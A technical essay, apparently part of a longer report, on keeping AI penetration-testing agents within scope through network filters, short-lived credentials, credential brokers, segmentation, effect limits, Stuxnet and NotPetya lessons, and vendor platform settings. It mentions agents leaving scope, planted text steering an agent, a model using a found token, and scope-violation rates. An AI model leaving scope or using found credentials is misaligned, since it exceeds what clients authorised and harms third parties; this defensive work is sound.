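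The filter should log permitted connections as well as refusals, on a machine the agent can't reach. A refusal may mean that the list is missing an entry, or it may be the first sign that the agent has misunderstood the scope. Shah describes a test in which an agent followed an application's behaviour towards a live system. The network control blocked the request, and Aikido's staff could see the attempt. GitHub's Copilot firewall reports both the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps a person tell a missing entry from an agent leaving scope.

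Aikido runs up to 250 agents at once, and its head of AI testing, Phillippe Dourassov, says five per cent of them are not always sensible. That is a vendor's rough remark, not a measurement, but it would mean about a dozen such agents in a run of 250. A person could follow a short list of refused connections, but not every command from that many agents.

If the client withdraws a system from scope during the test, the operator has to remove it from the allowlist and close any open connections to it. Firewalls commonly let traffic continue on connections that are already open, as the rules that simedw describes do for speed. The agent could otherwise keep using an open connection to the system after it had left the allowlist.

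The log on A also doesn't show what the agent reaches through B. It shows only permitted traffic to B, whether the agent is reading B's own files or the patient records on D. Only the clinic can see the connection from B to D, so someone there has to watch for it while the agent is running and be able to reach the operator immediately.

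## Giving the agent narrow and short-lived credentials

The outbound filter has to leave S open so that the agent can log in. After that, what the agent can do depends on the rights of the account it uses. The client and the operator can therefore limit the agent by giving it a credential that gives access to very little and expires soon. Unlike the filter on A, this limit still holds if the agent uses the credential from a captured machine.

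### What a credential carries

A credential has an identity, a set of permissions, an audience (the systems that accept it) and an expiry time. A password carries only the identity, and the systems that accept it determine the rest. The nurse's password from the earlier example gives an intruder all the nurse's rights on every clinic system that accepts logins through S, until somebody changes the password.

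Temporary credentials can restrict all four. On AWS, the usual way to get one is through a role, which is a set of permissions that a trusted person or program can take on for a limited time. AWS's *AssumeRole* documents the request that starts such a session. Suppose the clinic keeps its booking website's files in AWS storage and wants the agent to test access to them:

1. The clinic creates a role with two policies. The trust policy lists who may use the role, in this case the testing firm's AWS account, and the permissions policy lists what the role may do.
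2. The firm's administrator gives one issuing program the right to request the role.
3. The program sends AWS the role's identifier, a name for the session, a duration and, optionally, a session policy that narrows the permissions further.
4. AWS checks the trust policy and returns a three-part credential, consisting of an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token.
5. The agent's tools use the credential for their requests, and AWS checks each one against the permissions.
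6. When the session expires, AWS refuses further requests until the issuing program starts a new session.

The shortest duration is 15 minutes, and the default is one hour. The role's owner can set the maximum from one to 12 hours.

The program that issues the credentials should run on a machine the agent can't reach. The session policy is optional and the caller chooses it, so an agent that could request credentials itself could leave the policy out. For the same reason, the session should not be allowed to take on other roles.

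### The overlap of two policies

Let R be the actions that the role's policy permits and S′ the actions that the session policy permits. The session's effective permissions E are the overlap:

E = R ∩ S′

In an example from AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a role can list, read, write and delete files in one storage area. The session policy permits only listing, reading and writing, so the session can't delete anything. Even if the session policy also permitted access to a second storage area, the session wouldn't have that access, because the role doesn't.

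This arrangement suits a penetration test because the client and the operator can each narrow the agent's access independently. The clinic sets R when it creates the role. The firm sets S′ for each run, and a mistake there can't give the agent more access than the clinic allowed.

AWS also lets an owner attach a policy to a resource, such as a storage area, and this can change the result in two ways. A rule that explicitly denies an action overrides every rule that permits it. But if a resource's policy grants access to the session by name, the session policy doesn't limit that access, as AWS explains in its overview of policies. With D for the denied actions and Q for the actions granted to the named session, the full formula is:

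E = ((R ∩ S′) ∪ Q) − D

An operator who reads only the session policy could underestimate what the agent can do, because other policies may grant access to that session by name. Giving each run a new session name avoids this, since no existing policy will mention it.

### OAuth tokens and SSH certificates

Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program gets an access token from an authorisation server and sends it with each request. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each token only the privileges that the task requires and limiting it to particular resources and actions, on a single server where possible. These limits are called scopes, but they may be narrower or broader than the scope of an engagement.

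The limits on a token work only if the receiving server checks the token's audience and permitted actions on every request and refuses any that don't match. In a penetration test, that server may be the target, and testers often look for missing checks of this kind. A client shouldn't rely on a token's limits to contain the agent if the test is meant to find out whether the application enforces them.

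SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to servers remotely. Traditionally, an administrator copies each user's public key to the servers, where it can stay unchanged for months or years, as Cloudflare's *Short-lived certificates (legacy)* points out. The alternative is a certificate, which combines a key with identity details and limits and is signed by a trusted authority. OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, defines certificate fields for the account names covered, the start and end times, the addresses the certificate may be used from, and a single command that replaces whatever the user asked to run. Miller's *SSH Certificate Format* (2026) is a draft standard for such certificates.

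The address field is especially useful for an intrusion agent, because a certificate that works only from A won't work for anyone who copies it elsewhere. Port forwarding, which relays other connections through an SSH login, is an easy way to pivot, and the server refuses it unless the certificate permits it. But an agent that can run its own programs on the server can still open connections from there, unless the certificate limits the login to a fixed command.

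An OpenSSH certificate without an address field works from anywhere, and one with an empty list of accounts is valid for every account, so the operator has to fill in both fields. OpenSSH is stricter about unknown restrictions. A server must reject a certificate that contains one, though it may ignore an unknown permission.

| | AWS role session | OAuth access token | SSH certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
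| Identity | The role and the session name | The program, usually acting for a user | An identifier for the logs and a list of accounts |
| Permissions | Overlap of the role's policy and the session policy | Resources and actions that the issuer attached | The login account's rights, less any restrictions in the certificate |
| Audience | AWS services | Ideally one server | Servers that trust the signing authority |
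| Expiry | 15 minutes to 12 hours | The issuer decides | Start and end times in the certificate |
| Who enforces the limits | AWS | Each receiving server | Each SSH server |

An SSH server checks a certificate's validity dates at login, so a connection that is already open can continue after the certificate expires. The operator has to close it separately.

### How much a leaked credential exposes

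Credentials can leak from a test even if nobody attacks the tester. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that shared or long-lived test credentials can end up in logs, test files and reports of findings. With an AI agent, they also reach the model provider if the model reads them, because the control program sends the provider a record of what the model has read at each step.

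Suppose a software company stores 1.2 million patient files for 40 clinics with 30,000 patients each. Each clinic is a tenant, meaning a customer with its own separate part of a shared system. The company hires a firm to test the service using one clinic's part. The company could give the firm's AI agent either a permanent administrator key or a 15-minute session that can only read that clinic's files.

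Now suppose the credential leaks and a thief starts copying files immediately. With N files within reach, a copying speed of r files per second and T seconds before the credential stops working, the thief gets at most min(N, r × T) files. If nobody notices the leaked administrator key for 30 days, the results are:

| | Permanent administrator key | 15-minute read-only session for one clinic |
|---|---|---|
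| Time before it stops working | 30 days | 15 minutes at most |
| Files it can open | 1,200,000 | 30,000 |
| Files copied at 10 per second | 1,200,000, in about 33 hours | 9,000 |
| Files copied at 100 per second | 1,200,000, in about 3.3 hours | 30,000, in 5 minutes |
| Can the thief change or delete files? | Yes | No |

The session lasts less than a two-thousandth as long as the key, but at the higher speed a thief can still copy all of the clinic's files before it ends. The same is true at any speed above about 33 files per second. In that case, only the narrow permissions protect the other 39 clinics. The company could reduce the loss to almost nothing by creating a test tenant with 50 invented patients and giving the agent access only to that.

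Credential expiry does little to control the agent itself. An agent making one call every 20 seconds can make 45 calls in a 15-minute session, and the issuing program then gives it a new session so that it can continue. Over an eight-hour night it would use 32 sessions and always have a valid one. Short sessions mainly help after a leak or at the end of a run, when access stops even if nobody remembers to remove it. They also let the operator check on the agent regularly, because the issuing program can refuse to renew the session if the log shows an out-of-scope call.

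If 15 minutes is too long to wait, the role's owner can cancel the session. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* denies all access to sessions that began before the cancellation, or up to about 30 seconds after it. This blocks everyone using the role, so each engagement should have its own role. The procedure doesn't cancel permanent keys, which the owner has to disable separately.

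### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a proxy that holds the secret and adds it to requests it approves. To log in to S, the clinic's agent sends the broker a login request with no password. The broker checks that the request is for S and the test account, adds the password and forwards the request.

After a login, the service replies with a session token, and anyone who has it can use the account until the token expires. The broker must therefore keep the token too and give the agent a placeholder that works only through the broker. It also has to search replies for the secret before passing them on, because some websites display parts of the request they received.

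With this design, the agent can't write the password in a report, send it to the model provider or use it from a captured machine. Planted text can't make it reveal the password either. A vault stores secrets securely but, unlike a broker, hands them over on request, so an agent that fetches a password from a vault holds it from then on.

A broker also has drawbacks. Remote logins and databases each need a broker that handles their protocol, and a broker that holds many secrets is a valuable target for attackers. Like the filter, it should run on a separate machine.

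### The confused deputy

A broker prevents the agent from holding the credential but not from misusing it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar problem at the computing company Tymshare about eleven years earlier. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

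Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. The user couldn't have written to the billing file directly. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there.

A broker can make the same mistake as the compiler. Suppose the testing firm also works for a dental practice, and the same broker holds both clients' credentials. If the broker chooses a credential based on the client named in the request, the agent testing the clinic could name the dental practice by mistake, and the broker would log the agent in there with a valid password.

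AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes the same danger for any company that works in many customers' accounts. Role identifiers aren't secret, so one customer can give the company the identifier of another customer's role and cause it to open the wrong account. To prevent this, the company creates an external ID for each customer and includes it whenever it requests a role on that customer's behalf. Each role's trust policy requires the ID of the customer who owns the role. Customers can't change which ID the company sends, so a request for someone else's role is refused. A testing firm can apply the same principle by having the broker identify the client from the run that sent the request, regardless of what the agent wrote in it.

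This keeps clients apart, but the agent can still ask the broker to do something forbidden within the right client's system, such as cancelling a real patient's appointment. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. Instead of accepting any patient number, the broker could give the agent one reference for each record it may open, so the agent would have no way to request other records.

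In a penetration test, this can remove what the client wants to test. A common website flaw lets a patient see another patient's record by changing the number in a request, and the agent can find the flaw only if it can change the number. The clinic can make the test safer by creating two test patients and having the broker accept only their numbers. The agent can then log in as one patient and try to open the other's record.

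The agent is a kind of deputy too, because it acts for the operator while reading text that other people wrote. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will make confused deputies far more common and also recommends capabilities. With a broker, text planted on a target website can't be used to steal the test account's password, but it might lead the agent to request something harmful, which the broker will approve if its rules allow it.

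### Credentials that the agent finds

These controls apply to credentials that the client or operator issues. During a penetration test, the agent also finds credentials inside the target, such as passwords in configuration files, keys on servers and tokens in memory. These give the agent whatever rights their owners had.

If E is what the issued credentials permit, and the agent finds k others with permissions F₁ to F_k, it can do anything in:

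E ∪ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F_k

The session policy limits the credentials the agent is given but has no effect on any others it finds. In the example of the 40 clinics, the agent starts with read access to 30,000 files. If it finds an administrator's key in a forgotten backup, it can read, change or delete all 1.2 million files.

| | Issued credential | Found credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose its permissions | Client and operator, for this test | Its owner or their employer, for other work |
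| Expiry | Set for the run | Possibly none |
| Name in the logs | The test's session or account | The owner's name |
| Who can cancel it | Client, and often the operator | Client, or a third party if it belongs to one |

The credentials an agent finds during a test are often broader than any the client would issue for it. AWS tells its customers to give outside companies a role with temporary credentials and never a permanent key, but a company that follows this advice with its testers may still have old keys on its own servers. The problem also occurs outside security testing. In a simulated coding task, GPT-6 Astra used a token it had found.

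The agent may not even need to see a password, because B's usual connection to D already has all the rights of B's account.

### Reducing the risk from found credentials

The client can create test accounts that give the agent enough access to do its job. AWS's advice on testing environments recommends using dedicated test credentials, changing them after each assessment, and regularly checking the access logs. Good test accounts also make the agent less likely to use other people's. If the agent finds the nurse's password and the clinic wants to know what an intruder could do with it, it can create an account with the same permissions on invented patient records. The agent can then demonstrate the danger without impersonating anyone.

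The rules should also tell the agent to report any credentials it finds without using them, as Microsoft's rules require of human testers. The report should include the account name and where the agent found the password, but not the password itself. The clinic's staff can check whether the password still works. The broker can enforce the ban on using found credentials for logins from A to S, but on a captured machine the ban depends on the agent following its instructions.

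The clinic should change a found credential as soon as the agent reports it, because a final report might come weeks later. The change can interrupt normal work. For example, if the clinic changes the password that B uses for D, it has to update the booking software at the same time or patients can't make appointments. Cancelling AWS sessions doesn't stop anyone who can still request the role from starting a new session half a minute later. If the agent controls a server that has the right to use the role, the clinic has to remove that right or take the server back before cancelling the sessions.

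Finally, the client already has the test's addresses from the operator, so it can easily set an alert for any login from them with an account not created for the test. If the agent uses the nurse's password from A, the clinic will know within minutes and can phone the operator. AWS also includes session names in its activity logs, so a request from A without one of the test's session names probably means that the agent is using a key it found.

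An alert that covers only logins from A will miss a login from a captured machine, so the clinic should add W and B to the alert once the agent has taken them over. A nurse's account logging in from B would be suspicious, since nurses don't work on the application server. But B's own account connects to D all day, and the alert can't distinguish the agent's use of that account from the booking software's.

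A state operator can apply only the reporting rule, because the other measures need the help of the target's owner.

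## Limits inside the target network and limits on effects

A client that owns its network can add limits where the operator's filter and credentials don't apply. It can block connections between its own systems (a reachability limit) or restrict what anyone can do on them (an effect limit). A network can have either limit without the other.

### Reachability and effect

To compare the two kinds exactly, let R again be the set of systems the agent might get to. For each system x in R, let F(x) be the set of effects the agent could have on x, such as reading a record, deleting it or stopping a program. Everything the agent could do is then a set of pairs:

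C = {(x, e) : x is in R and e is in F(x)}

A reachability limit removes a system x from R, along with every pair containing x. An effect limit removes an effect from F(x) but leaves x in R. The agent can't break the scope if the engagement authorises every pair in C.

With the operator's filter in place and the connection from B to D cut, R contains only W, B and S. But the agent can take over B, and an intruder who controls a server can usually do anything to it. While the connection is down, new bookings pile up on B, and the agent could delete them all. Patients would then arrive for appointments that the clinic knew nothing about, even though the agent had contacted only the systems it was allowed to.

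The clinic could instead leave the connection open but restrict B's account on D to looking up appointment times. The agent could then take over B and open the database, but it couldn't see a diagnosis or change a record. The harm would be small, but D is out of scope, so connecting to it would still break the rules of engagement. The agent could also look for a flaw in the database software that would give it more rights than B's account has. If it found one, the effect limit would fail, and the agent might be able to continue to L.

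The formula leaves out effects that travel in ordinary data. If the agent puts false bookings on B while the connection is closed, B will send them to D as soon as the clinic reopens it. The clinic should check B's queue before reopening the connection.

### What only the network's owner can add

Segmentation divides a network into parts separated by firewalls that permit only listed connections. The clinic's firewall could let B open database connections to D but refuse remote logins and file sharing. Patients lose no service, and the clinic is also better protected from real intruders. However, D stays in R, because the agent can use the database connection.

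A penetration test also examines the segmentation itself. If the firewall's rules contain a mistake, the agent will probably discover it by getting through, which puts it out of scope. A client that wants segmentation to contain the agent should have its own staff check the firewall from B before the test starts.

The clinic can also block a connection at the edge of the scope during the test. Blocking B from D would stop appointments, but blocking D from L would be less disruptive because laboratory orders can usually wait overnight. It would also protect the only system whose owner has not agreed to the test. The clinic should put this block on a separate firewall, since an agent that took over D could change any settings on D.

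Every block makes the test less realistic. Suppose B's password also opens an administrator's account on D, so anyone who breaks into the booking website could read or delete every patient's record. With B cut off from D, the agent can't find this fault. The report would describe how the agent took over B but wouldn't mention the records, and the clinic's managers might conclude that the records are safe. The tester should therefore list every blocked connection as untested.

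A copy of the network avoids this loss. The clinic builds duplicates of W, B, S and D on a separate network with invented patients, and the agent can move through all of them and destroy anything there. But a copy built from the clinic's own records will include only the connections the clinic knows about, and forgotten connections are among the most useful things a tester finds. Nobody works on the copy, so the agent can't find out whether a nurse would open a malicious file. The clinic can't copy L and would have to replace it with a dummy server that accepts orders.

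If the clinic instead copies the live systems' disks, the copies will include forgotten settings, but also valid passwords and real patient data. The clinic would have to change the passwords and remove the data before giving the agent access.

| Arrangement (with the filter on A in place) | Reachable set R | Pivoting the test can examine | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit inside the clinic | W, B, S, D, L | W to B, B to D, D to L | Puts patient records and the laboratory at risk |
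| Block from D to L | W, B, S, D | W to B, B to D | Laboratory orders wait; patient records still at risk |
| Block from B to D | W, B, S | W to B | Bookings stop |
| Isolated clone with a dummy L | Copies only | W to B, B to D, as far as the copy matches | Cost of building it; misses undocumented connections and staff behaviour |

The clinic could run the test in two parts. In the first, the agent attacks the live website and stops at B, with the connection to D blocked during quiet hours. In the second, it starts from a copy of B in the clone and tries to go further. This would find the reused password if the clinic copied the account settings accurately.

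### Limits on effects

The easiest limit on effects to understand is read-only mode, in which the agent can read data but not change it. The clinic can set this up with a database account without write permission. If the agent has no general shell access, the operator can instead leave every write command out of its tools. Neither method protects confidentiality, and a very large query can still slow the database for other users.

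An operator can also replace a working payload, the part of an attack program that acts once the program has got in, with a harmless proof of access. Besides reporting which account it controls on B, the agent can create an empty, randomly named file there for the clinic's staff to find and delete. The break-in itself may still do harm. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible Cyber Offense*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, warn that attack tools can stall important programs, crash the computer or delete data.

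Caps on rate and volume prevent different harms, and an operator needs both. A cap of one request per second keeps the agent from overloading the website. But if each request returns one patient's record, the agent can read 28,800 records in an eight-hour night, nearly all the records of a clinic with 30,000 patients. A separate cap of five records would prevent this and still let the agent prove most faults.

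Bans on publishing and messaging protect people who don't appear in R. B may send appointment reminders, so an agent that controls it could text every patient. The operator's filter doesn't cover B, so the clinic should switch the reminders off during the test or send them to a test number.

An expiry date makes any program the agent leaves behind stop working after the engagement ends, even if somebody forgets to remove it. It doesn't undo changes the program has already made, and it relies on the compromised machine's clock.

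Finally, a payload can check where it is running before it acts. The operator describes the intended target by details such as its name, hardware and installed software, and the payload stops if the machine doesn't match. If someone at the laboratory opened a file that the agent had meant for B, the payload would find that L did not match and stop. It would still have run on L and read a few facts about it, which is out of scope, but the laboratory would lose nothing.

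### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two state operations show how much a check of this kind can matter. Both used software that spread by itself between computers and reached many organisations its makers probably had no interest in.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It sabotaged industrial equipment by changing the code on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier* by the security company Symantec, the computers used to program these controllers often have no network connection, but Stuxnet could reach them on removable drives. It also spread over local networks and inside the project files that engineers share.

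By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent were in Iran. The real number was probably higher, because Symantec could see only computers that were able to contact Stuxnet's control servers. The worm kept a record of each computer it infected, and Symantec used samples of it to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Those infections covered 1,800 network domains, and Symantec concluded that Stuxnet had escaped through the organisations' work with their partners, which corresponds to going from D to L in the clinic example.

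On nearly all of these computers, the destructive part never ran. Before changing a controller, Stuxnet checked that:

- the controller was one particular Siemens model with one particular communications module
- it was connected to at least 33 drives, which control the speed of motors, from either of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish.

The code it then installed watched the drives and waited until it had recorded about 13 days of operation between 807 and 1,210 hertz before raising the frequency to 1,410 hertz. About 27 days later, it dropped the frequency to 2 hertz. An analysis reposted on Seenthis says it is increasingly accepted that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Iranian site. That analysis is much weaker evidence than Symantec's study of the code.

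Stuxnet also had two limits on its spread. It stopped infecting computers after 24 June 2012, but by then it had been public for about two years. A copy on a removable drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. That slows an outbreak but doesn't limit its total size, and capping that would require a count shared by all the copies. If each of the three computers passed the worm to one new drive, the number of new infections would triple every round, and the tenth round alone would add 59,049.

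NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to an accounting program that many of them used, then spread inside their networks and beyond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2018) reports that it infected about 200,000 computers, encrypting their data and making it useless. The malware didn't need a particular industrial set-up, so an infected computer in a shipping company suffered much the same damage as one in a Ukrainian ministry.

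In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. It put the combined losses of a large American drug company, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express and the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley at nearly $1 billion. Heritage Valley lost access to patient lists, medical histories and laboratory records for about a week, according to the indictment as reported by The Washington Times (2020). The shipping company Maersk spent roughly another $300 million on its recovery.

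| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Computers infected | About 100,000 by September 2010 | About 200,000 |
| Concentration | About 60% of infected computers in Iran | About 80% of the damage in Ukraine, by ESET's estimate |
| Where the destructive part ran | Controllers that met the conditions above | Wherever the malware ran |
| Cost to outsiders | Finding and removing the worm | Lost data and stopped business |

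Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports an estimate by the security company ESET which implies that NotPetya's harm was quite concentrated geographically. The figures for NotPetya and Stuxnet measure different things, but they give no reason to think that Stuxnet stayed within one country any better. Stuxnet did less harm to outsiders because its payload did so little on their machines.

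Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the makers' aims differed. The White House described NotPetya as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and if that is right, its makers may have wanted wide damage. But the comparison shows that a reachability limit can fail on a very large scale without disaster if the effect limit holds.

### Operators who don't own the network

A state operator can't add limits that need the target owner's help, but it can build a copy of the target. Symantec believes Stuxnet's makers needed a mirrored environment with the right controllers and other hardware to test their code. It says the full development cycle may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, besides testers and managers. Testing on a copy protects the target from untested code, but it doesn't restrict where the finished tool goes.

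The operator therefore depends mostly on limits on effects built into its own tools. Adams and colleagues propose that governments agree on technical standards for such operations. They doubt that broad bans, such as one on all attacks through software suppliers, would work, because the terms are ambiguous and governments have little reason to believe their rivals will comply. Narrower standards are easier to verify, since investigators can often tell afterwards how carefully an intruder behaved.

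Their standards include testing tools on a cyber range (an imitation network) and choosing targets carefully. They would extend the list of forbidden targets to the machines an intruder passes through on the way. They point out that Russian state hackers have pivoted from medical devices when less dangerous machines were available. Worms should have clear boundaries, a kill switch that lets operators stop them at any time, and code that checks the environment before acting. Operators should also log their actions and keep criminals out of any backdoors they install.

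Adams and colleagues compare two recently disclosed operations in which intruders gained access to far more networks than interested them. Russian operators put a backdoor into a product of the software company SolarWinds, and thousands of organisations installed it. The operators disabled almost all of these backdoors without using them and went further into only a few chosen networks, but the other organisations still had to work out whether anyone had been inside. Hackers whom the White House identified as Chinese government operatives instead put backdoors on any vulnerable Microsoft Exchange email server they could find. These backdoors had easily guessed passwords, which left tens of thousands of networks open to ransomware gangs.

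A kill switch is less dependable than Adams and colleagues suggest, because it needs a working connection. Stuxnet could receive new code from two control servers, and it contained a routine for removing itself. But the computers that mattered most were unlikely to have internet access. From 22 August 2010, Symantec saw no new infections reported from Iran, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. Defenders later redirected the servers' addresses to take control away from the attackers. At that point nobody could have recalled the worm. An expiry date works without a connection. A short one that the operator has to renew is better still, because the program then stops if it loses contact.

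### The British principles and their critics

Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, carries out the country's offensive cyber operations. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the force commits itself to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Its capabilities should be "predictable and controllable", with risks in proportion to the outcome. Planners study the target's systems in advance, and each operation must pass several stages of approval based on its feasibility, benefits and risks. According to The Record, the force contrasts this approach with "reckless" attacks such as NotPetya and the Microsoft Exchange operation.

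The force also describes building reusable blocks of capability that need as little tailoring as possible, because it can't develop a new tool for every threat. This is sensible, but it makes precision harder. Stuxnet did little harm to outsiders largely because its makers had tailored it to one kind of installation. For a reusable tool to be equally safe, someone has to set and test its target conditions again for each operation.

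Outside experts have criticised the statement for what it leaves out. In *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, a collection of comments from the British defence think tank RUSI, Pia Hüsch argues that the international law the force commits itself to is far from clear. Britain counts fewer operations as violations of another state's sovereignty than many other governments do. Joe Devanny asks for more detail on how the force applies its principles. Without that detail, outsiders can't check whether a particular tool has a target condition or an expiry date. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, notes that there is still no commonly accepted framework for judging whether a cyberattack is responsible.

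Other critics think the principles restrain Britain too much. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a volume funded by the National Cyber Force, Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos argue that adversaries will not show the same restraint and that war will reward speed and large-scale disruption. Yet they rank campaigns against hospitals, water and food supplies lowest for compliance with the laws of war. Charl van der Walt and co-authors reply that Russia and China also work under constraints, though different ones, and that clear principles help operators by defining their objectives and limits.

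The proposal with the most direct consequences for scope comes from DW, a serving official of the force who writes under initials. DW would replace "precise" with "proportionate". A defender can close a planned route within hours and force the operators to start planning again, so DW would give them boundaries and let autonomous tools switch quickly to other targets within them. DW insists that this doesn't mean indiscriminate attacks.

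A program can check whether a controller has 33 drives attached more easily than it can judge whether the harm from attacking an unfamiliar system would be proportionate, because proportionality depends on who relies on the system. Under DW's proposal, the tool would have to make that judgement about systems nobody had studied beforehand, so the people approving an operation would no longer know exactly what they were approving.

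### An agent has no fixed payload

Most of these standards assume a payload written in advance, whose effects are set by its code. Stuxnet's makers could test its effects before releasing it, and Symantec could later work them out from the code in captured copies. An intrusion agent chooses its commands as it goes, so its possible effects on a compromised machine are everything in F(x). Testing the agent on a cyber range only shows what it did in those runs.

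An operator can restore some predictability by letting the agent choose among fixed effects. The agent might have one tool that creates a proof file and another that reads a single record, each with its own target check, cap and expiry date. The agent decides when to use a tool, but the tool's code determines the effect, so the operator can test it in advance like any other payload. As with typed tools on the attack machine, the limit holds only if the agent has no general shell, and the agent loses some capability.

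The agent's judgement can still be useful, because the agent might notice something that no programmer thought to check, such as a machine name that suggests a hospital ward. Adams and colleagues write that a smarter worm is almost always a safer one. The operator should let the agent's judgement stop an action but never authorise one that the fixed check refuses.

Suppose the fixed check wrongly accepts 1 per cent of out-of-scope machines, and the agent wrongly accepts 30 per cent, roughly Claude Opus 4.8's violation rate in ScopeBench. If their errors are independent and both must approve an action, they let through 0.3 per cent. If either can approve it alone, they let through about 31 per cent, which is worse than using only the check. In practice their errors may overlap, for example if both rely on the same outdated list of who owns which machine, and requiring both would then help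 less.

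## Scope controls in commercial automated testing platforms

Several companies sell penetration tests that an AI agent carries out. The customer names a target and adjusts some settings on a web form, then starts the test. Those settings have to define much of the scope that a signed agreement and a few conversations would define in an ordinary engagement.

Nearly all the public evidence about these products comes from the vendors. Their documentation describes what a product should do, and a bug that let an agent out of scope would not appear there. Sprocket Security, itself a vendor, complained in *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* (August 2026) that almost no vendor discloses what it forbids its agents to do.

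XBOW, Aikido, Escape and AWS Security Agent mainly test web applications, so their scope is mostly a list of domain names and paths. Horizon3's NodeZero can test a company's internal network. Such a test is meant to move between machines, and its boundary is usually a range of IP addresses. The security company Rapid7 has built a system for its own testers and described it publicly. Pentera also sells automated tests, but its *Safety by design* (2021) gives only general assurances that the product stays within defined boundaries, which is too little detail for a comparison.

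### Proving the right to attack

A testing firm can ask its client who owns each server, but a platform that takes orders through a web form needs an automatic way to check ownership. Shah argues in *AI Pentesting* that without such a check the platform becomes a general attack tool, and that a customer's own declaration isn't enough.

Aikido and AWS both ask the customer to prove control of a domain. The IETF, the body that writes internet standards, calls this domain control validation. For the clinic, it would work like this:

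1. The clinic enters `book.clinic.example` as a target.
2. The product generates a unique value.
3. The clinic publishes the value in its DNS records, the public entries that say where a domain name leads, or in a file on its web server.
4. The product looks for the value and unlocks the domain if it finds it.

Aikido's *Scope of Assessment* requires this check for every domain in scope. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* extends one successful check to all subdomains. That saves time, but a subdomain can lead to somebody else's server, such as the recruitment company's in the earlier example. The clinic could pass the check honestly and then add that server as a target. Requiring a file on each subdomain would provide better evidence, because the recruitment company would have to agree to host it.

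For a private application inside the customer's cloud network, AWS can instead check that the domain name resolves to a private IP address. This check doesn't identify an owner either, since any organisation can use the same private addresses.

A testing firm may have the clinic's permission but no access to its DNS records or web server. AWS lets such a customer open a support case and explain why it is authorised, so the check then depends on a person's judgement.

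The other vendors say less about how they check that customers own their targets. In XBOW's *Enterprise quick start*, an administrator adds each application, and XBOW then checks that it can reach the target and log in. Logging in proves little about ownership, because ordinary users, such as a clinic's patients, can do that too. Customers of XBOW's Lightspeed service get their accounts through its sales team, which could ask about ownership. NodeZero's customers run a script on a machine inside the network they want to test, which shows that they have access to the machine but not that they own the network.

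### Lists of domains and paths

Before a test, XBOW logs in to the target and explores it to find the domains it uses. It then proposes a scope, and each domain in it gets one of three labels under XBOW's *Scope configuration*. The agents may attack "Attackable" domains, may only visit "Allow Visit" domains, and may not contact "Blocked" domains. XBOW enforces these boundaries at the network level and blocks any domain that isn't listed.

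The customer should read the proposal carefully, partly because XBOW's documentation is inconsistent. According to *Scope configuration*, XBOW marks newly found subdomains of the target as "Allow Visit", but according to *Run assessment*, it marks them as "Attackable". For the clinic, the label could decide whether the agents attack the recruitment company.

XBOW also has several ways to exclude part of a website, and they aren't equally strong. It enforces a blocked URL, but listing features to avoid in the "Priorities" box only makes the agents less likely to test them. A customer who typed "leave billing alone" there might reasonably think billing was off limits, unless they had found the page where XBOW clearly explains the difference. Written safety rules get somewhat more weight than priorities, because XBOW gives them to the attacking agents as constraints and a separate safety-checker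 agent uses them to judge planned actions.

Customers also have a financial reason to make the list of permitted domains too broad. XBOW warns that blocking a domain the target needs can end an assessment early and waste the credits the customer paid for. A customer who has lost a test this way may permit every domain XBOW finds in the next one.

Like Escape's strict mode, Aikido automatically permits some requests that the customer hasn't listed. According to Aikido's *Safety Measures*, these are requests for static files, such as images, and requests to developer tool platforms. A client who has promised a third party that the test won't contact its servers needs to know about these exceptions.

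According to AWS's *Create a penetration test*, customers can list target URLs and paths to exclude, as well as the accessible services mentioned earlier. The document doesn't explain what enforces these lists. But if the target is private, the test runs from the customer's own cloud network, and the customer chooses the security group (AWS's term for a set of firewall rules) that controls its traffic. The clinic could use the security group to filter outbound traffic, and could check that filter without relying on the testing product.

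### Escape's three layers

Escape enforces scope in three places. Suppose the clinic uses strict mode and lists only its booking website, which links to test results on the laboratory's server.

Escape's first layer of scope control is the prompt. It includes the scope in the agents' instructions, so an agent that sees an out-of-scope link will probably not follow it.

The second layer is a check inside Escape's own software. If the agent tries to open the link anyway, the software compares it with the scope rules and should block it.

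The third layer is the network. Traffic from the agent's browser and code tools passes through a proxy. If the agent writes a script that requests a page on W and then follows a redirect to L, the proxy blocks the request to L.

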